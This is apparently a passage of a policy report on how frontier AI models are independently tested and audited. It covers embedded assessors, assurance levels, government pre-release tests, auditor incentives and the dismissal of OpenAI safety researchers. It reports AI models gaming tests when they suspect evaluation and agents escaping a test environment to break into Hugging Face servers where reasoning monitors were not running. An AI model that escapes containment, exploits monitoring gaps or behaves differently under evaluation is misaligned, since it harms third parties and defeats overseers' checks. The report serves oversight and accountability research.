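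Developers and outside testers may also test different versions of a system. A developer may test a model before adding safeguards, to learn what it can do, and again afterwards, to learn what users can get out of it. An outsider who uses the public service can test only the version with safeguards. If the outsider finds less dangerous ability than the developer did, the safeguards may simply have worked.

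Developers and outside testers have different incentives. A developer wants its model to look safe, a contestant gets paid for breaking it, and a security company that reports alarming results may sell the remedy. These motives influence what people look for and when they stop looking, though they don't make anyone's findings false. They also affect what gets published. A company can run ten tests and describe only the seven that went well, while an outside group can leave out a test that found nothing, since nobody would read about it. Comparing only published results therefore exaggerates the difference between developers' findings and those of outside testers.

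Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which can make a developer's results and an outsider's equally misleading. OpenAI reports that when Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions, the model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected an evaluation.

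Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. An outsider's test avoids this problem while it stays new or private. This may be the best argument for Gray Swan's secrecy, though it supports independent testing and counts against openness.

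### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

More reliable findings make a system safer only if the developer acts on them, which is the third of the five conditions. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for evidence of such action on 1,120 findings from 449 outside reports that appeared between March 2023 and August 2026. Its researchers judged that 179 of the findings concerned a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response, meaning a measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company explicitly linked to the finding.

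The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because some may have fixed a problem without announcing it or without crediting whoever reported it. Without an announcement, a customer who reads that testers broke a model's safeguards in March usually has to try the same attack to find out whether it still works in June.

There is no matching figure for problems that developers find themselves, so the study can't show that companies neglect outsiders' findings more than their own. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a LessWrong post from June 2025, one critic faulted the way companies interpret their own evaluations and doubted that the results would affect safeguards or release decisions much in practice. With open-source software, by contrast, anyone can read the code that fixes a problem.

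### Openness and independence

The cases differ in who did the testing and in what was public.

| Case | Who tested | What was public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | A competitor | The results |
| Challenge to Anthropic's classifiers | Anyone | Entry to the contest, and the counts |
| DEF CON test of OLMo | Anyone at the conference | The model, its training data and its documentation |
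| Gray Swan's tracker | A company that also sells tests to developers | The methods in outline, and the results |
| Kouremetis's audit | A security company | The audit's method and results |

None of these comparisons separates the effect of openness from the effect of testers' independence, and no published study appears to have done so. In every row the testers came from outside the developer, so the table doesn't show how a developer's own staff would have done with the same material. The contest for OLMo, the only fully open model, was also a different kind from all the others.

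Anthropic's hidden-objective test and the KernelBench trial compared different levels of access to a system, and both suggest that more access helps testers. But a developer can give testers that access under a confidentiality agreement, so neither result shows that the public needs it too.

A proper study would use several similar models, each with flaws that the organisers had planted and recorded. Both the developer and outside organisations would supply teams. Some teams from each group would work in confidence, while the rest would work on models whose weights, code and tests were public and could use any reports from strangers. All the teams would have the same budget and the same reward for a confirmed flaw, and judges would not know which team had sent which report. If outside teams found more flaws than the developer's under both arrangements, the difference would be due to their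 independence. Openness would explain any improvement that both kinds of team showed under the public arrangement.

A planted flaw in an obscure test model would attract few volunteers, while a famous model would attract thousands, as OpenClaw did once it was popular. An experiment could measure how much public material helps people who are already looking for flaws, but not easily how many more people would start looking because of publication.

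## Independent assessment without publication

A developer can have a system independently examined without publishing it by inviting a few qualified outsiders, showing them more than it would ever release, and binding them to keep most of it confidential. Attackers then learn little, and someone competent is certain to examine the system. For example, the teams that found Claude's hidden objective needed its weights and training data, and a developer can provide both under a confidentiality agreement. However, everyone else has to trust the assessors, and the developer usually decides whether to give them access.

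### What embedded assessors can see

Most outside testers have had only black-box access to a finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too limited. In an embedded assessment, independent assessors usually work in the developer's offices, with the same access as employees who do similar work. They can test internal systems, question staff and read records such as incident reports, then check each source against the others.

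Independent assessors need access to more than the model because some risks depend on how a developer uses its own models. AI companies now have agents write code, run experiments and help train later models, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. How much harm such an agent could do depends on its permissions, the software that monitors it, and whether anyone reads the warnings in time, and testing the model alone would not reveal any of these.

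In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal activity, but the monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on the security tests in which the escape happened. Total coverage can therefore be high even when monitoring is missing where the danger is greatest, and an outsider who can only send prompts cannot find that gap. Anthropic later disclosed three break-ins by its own models during security testing.

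Tests of a model's final version can also miss what happened during training. While OpenAI was training o3, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may show a worrying tendency halfway through training and later stop expressing it in words, even though the tendency remains. Assessors inside the company can test the copies saved during training.

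Charnock and colleagues also argue that having outsiders work on site is safer than giving them remote access, because attackers can steal the passwords and keys that remote access requires. One model is the patent lawsuit in the United States, where one side's experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer, take no copies away, and leave a log of every inspection.

### Inspectors in nuclear power and banking

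Other industries have had resident inspectors for a long time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps staff permanently inside those with assets above $500 billion. Resident inspectors see ordinary working days as well as the ones a company has prepared for. They may also grow friendly with the people they inspect, so some senior examiners cannot take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it.

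These inspectors work for the government, and the law lets them in. AI assessors mostly work for private organisations and enter because a developer has agreed to it, so a contract has to supply the independence that a statute gives a bank examiner. Charnock and colleagues recommend terms like these:

- The assessors get the same access as comparable employees, and the developer must give a reason whenever it refuses a request.
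- They disclose conflicts of interest and have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
- They control what their report says. The developer may correct errors and remove sensitive details, but may not remove a finding because it is embarrassing.
- The developer promises not to sue them for testing within the agreed limits.
- Serious problems that the developer leaves unresolved go to its board.

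The paper proposes that assessors stay with the developer continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months, because a developer's internal systems change so often that findings soon go out of date. Colleagues who don't work at the developer's offices could review the findings, to limit the risk that assessors become too friendly with the developer's staff.

### METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI

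The first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer took place in early 2026. METR (2026) reports that one of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made employees available to answer questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time METR announced the exercise. METR did not think any of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

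At first the public learned little more than that. Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some of METR's staff received a copy, with parts removed. METR published more detail in May, in a wider study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies had let METR publish the study without their approval, but it left out some supporting material and did not mark each omission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the missing material was not important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers cannot check this, but METR had seen the material and had less reason than the companies to play it down.

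The second assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI in July and August but spent six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, far too many to read, so they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and about a tenth of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report beyond an agreed description of the work, a much broader right than Charnock and colleagues recommend.

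These two cases show that a developer can host outsiders without disaster and that the outsiders find things worth fixing, but not how much the outsiders missed. One person working for three weeks can cover only part of one company's monitoring, while a popular open project or a public challenge can draw hundreds of people. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have since promised to host embedded assessors, and Amodei has promised them ongoing access.

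### Levels of assurance

The term "independently audited" could describe a week of sending prompts to a model or a year of work inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes, this is the best current practice |
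| AAL-2 | More about the company as a whole, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More again, taking fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | No |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them about anything significant | No |

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is also an argument against relying on openness. They think developers have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential and that most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. They want auditors to check a company's claims against private evidence and publish conclusions that other people can use, as financial auditors do. They also want each conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it change. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research,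 so they have a stake in the demand for audits.

As the bottom half of the table shows, AAL-4 can't currently be achieved, so no auditor can rule out that a company has shown it a cleaned-up version of its systems. Readers of xAI's published prompts had the same problem, because they couldn't tell whether Grok was using them. Embedded assessors are better placed because they can compare the documents they receive with what they see people doing, but they still depend on the company for nearly all their evidence.

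Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them. An auditor with perfect access can therefore still run an outdated test.

### Government tests before release

Government institutes also test models in confidence, and their public funding removes one source of bias. There is some evidence that developers act on the results. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had tested prototypes of its classifiers before they went live. The institutes had found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response. The same month, OpenAI wrote that it had fixed, within one business day, two vulnerabilities that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the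 product but found the flaws after its launch.

Both accounts come from the companies, which had little reason to publicise any finding they had ignored. Still, the accounts describe specific problems and repairs, while the Belfer Center found less public detail for most of the serious findings it studied. They also show how confidentiality helps with repairs, because the companies did not have to hurry to fix a problem before attackers who had read the same report could exploit it, as maintainers of open software often must.

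The US government expanded this kind of testing in 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on it in June, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the policy (Fortune, 2026). According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a blog post by the consultant Goryachev (2026), the resulting scheme lets companies submit a model up to 30 days before its public release. In return for access, the government protects their intellectual property and keeps their information confidential.

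Thirty days is short, given that METR covered only some of one company's systems in three weeks. A test triggered by a public release can also come too late, because the developer may already have been using the model internally for months, and the models in the Hugging Face incident were internal.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Private auditors will soon have much more of this work. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December after a meeting with the signatories.

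Each company agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

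Each signatory hires its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient, because a company can replace one that is too strict. A company can also shop around for a favorable report. If each auditor has a 30% chance of missing a serious problem, a company with such a problem that quietly tries three auditors, each working independently of the others, has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one clean report. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of every financial relationship, standard contract terms that prevent this kind of shopping, and other ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

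Some auditors want rules too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both articles come from people in the auditing business, where established firms gain when new rules keep out cheaper competitors. But the auditors are right that a buyer who only needs a certificate has little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

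Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, but a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes another possibility, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed: an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who based it on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. If this body assigned the testers, companies could not pick friendly ones, though they would probably still fund the body jointly.

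Ideological and social ties can compromise an assessor, as financial ones can. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and in which many people worry about catastrophic AI risk. An evaluator with those worries might exaggerate a danger, while one that depends on a developer's fees might understate it. Excluding everyone connected to the industry or the movement would leave very few qualified people. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer disclosure to a blanket ban, which makes sense while the field is so small.

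### What the public may see

After a confidential assessment, the public may get a detailed report, a summary, only a statement that the assessment took place, or nothing. Such a statement may be worse than nothing if people take it to mean that the developer passed.

Developers have reasons to limit what an assessment discloses. A detailed report may help attackers or competitors, and a court may demand the documents behind it. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. Some developers might therefore agree to an assessment only with an exit clause, which would let them block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the work.

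Such a clause would protect a developer less than it seems to, because a reader who sees dates and no findings will suspect serious problems. But a customer who suspects a problem still doesn't know what it is, and the suspicion would be unfair to a company that had blocked a report for a genuine security reason.

California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. The public doesn't automatically see this summary, which covers the information that embedded assessors would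 be best placed to check.

A developer that breaks its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But most frameworks contain few commitments that a company could be caught breaking. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that copied the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so limits on what is feasible don't fully explain the low scores.

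The scores measure what companies have promised in writing. Confidential assessors could find out whether a company does more or less than it promises. But if a framework says only that the company will pause development "as appropriate", an auditor can't easily conclude that the company has failed to comply. Illinois now requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's AI safety law, and those audits will have the same weakness wherever a developer's policy is vague. Because companies published their frameworks, Stelling and colleagues could at least show how vague the frameworks are.

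### When access ends

Nobody can take an open-weight model back from researchers who have downloaded it, but an assessor's access lasts only as long as the agreement. Amodei's and Altman's promises don't bind their companies as a law would. If a developer ends an assessment early, the assessors keep their knowledge, but confidentiality may prevent them from using it, and it soon goes out of date. A contract can reduce the damage by fixing access rights in advance and letting assessors announce that the work has stopped and why.

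Access to a company includes access to its employees, who know things that are not written down. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company described a "breach of trust" and said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

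The researchers disputed this. Korbak wrote that the company said it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors.

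Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to assessors can still break a rule about what to tell them, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Without seeing the policy, the messages and the investigation's findings, outsiders can't decide between the accounts.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Any employee METR questions now has a reason to check with a lawyer before answering. A few weeks earlier, Charnock and colleagues had warned that staff may censor themselves around assessors, and had recommended legal protection for the assessors. Employees who answer the questions may need that protection more, since they have more to lose. METR had already published its report on the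 break-in in late August, so the dismissals didn't suppress those findings, but they may limit what employees tell the next assessors.
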